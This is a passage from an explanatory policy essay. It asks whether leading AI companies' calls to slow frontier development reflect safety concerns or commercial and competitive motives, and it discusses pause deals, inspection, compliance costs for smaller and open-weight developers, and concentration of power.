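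He sees more promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. A short, late pause like this avoids most of the problems in the table, but cheating is still possible, so the deal depends on effective inspections.

### Do the leading companies want a slowdown for themselves?

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 and his main rivals agreed, some people suspected a commercial motive. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asked in its headline whether this was "a safety pause or a strategic retreat". The article noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to dominate the market before going public, which could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Asia Times suggested that the concentration of AI power might be a greater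 threat than AI escaping human control.

A slowdown could be profitable for the leading developers. In Gan's model, the common pace rule frees nearly all the compute that racing developers spend on capability research, which raises the share left for customers from 45% to about 95%. Each company could sell about twice as much computing without worrying that a rival would release something much better. Ordinary cartels attract members for the same reason.

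Smaller developers might do worse, because the fixed costs of audits and evaluators are a heavier burden on them. For example, a hypothetical rule that costs $100 million a year to follow would take 0.2% of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% from one that earns $500 million.

Once developers release an open-weight model, which anyone can download, they can't withdraw it or monitor its users, so a rule that requires either would effectively ban open release. Limits on chip exports, which are part of Amodei's plan, would also hold back the Chinese companies that make many of the best open models.

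Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, worries about who gets to make such decisions. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that many leaders of frontier companies are thoughtful people facing hard problems. But he argues that a company that controls access to the most advanced AI can start to see itself as the technology's governor, and that "good intentions are not a governance system". He prefers open science with many participants. This would spread power more widely but also bring back the danger that at least one developer is reckless.

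A rule that exempts developers until their models reach a dangerous level would protect most small companies. It would help open-weight developers less, because they are only months behind the leaders and would reach that level soon after them.

It is hard to tell from the companies' statements whether they are mainly concerned about safety or profit, because both motives could lead them to say the same things. For example, Amodei supports export controls, which weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but someone who sincerely wanted a careful leader to have more time would support them too. A company's behavior is useful evidence of its motive only when the two motives would lead it to act differently.

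One such difference is whether a company accepts disadvantages that its rivals don't share. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). It lost time while its rivals kept working, but it also had legal and reputational reasons to stop after such an embarrassing incident. Anthropic's six-week training delay is slightly better evidence of concern about safety, since no incident forced it.

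The kind of limit a company supports could be better evidence of its motives. A fixed cap on capability lets followers catch up with the leader, while a cap on the rate of improvement keeps the leader ahead, so a leader that mainly wanted to protect its position would prefer the second. Amodei has proposed both checkpoints at certain levels of capability and a limit on speed, so his plan is not clear evidence either way.

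It would also help to know whether companies support the same rules when they are behind. A company that supports a limit while it leads and opposes it after losing the lead is probably protecting its position. The leading companies overtake one another often enough for outsiders to check this within a year or two, if the proposals are specific enough to compare. Internal documents could provide stronger evidence, and the antitrust lawsuit over the alleged slowdown pact might make some public.

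A company with selfish motives may still ask for a good rule. Slowing down could prevent a catastrophe even if it also made Anthropic richer. But a selfish company is more likely to ask for requirements that hurt its competitors without making anyone safer, such as costly paperwork for small developers whose models aren't dangerous. So governments should consult the companies but not let them write the rules.
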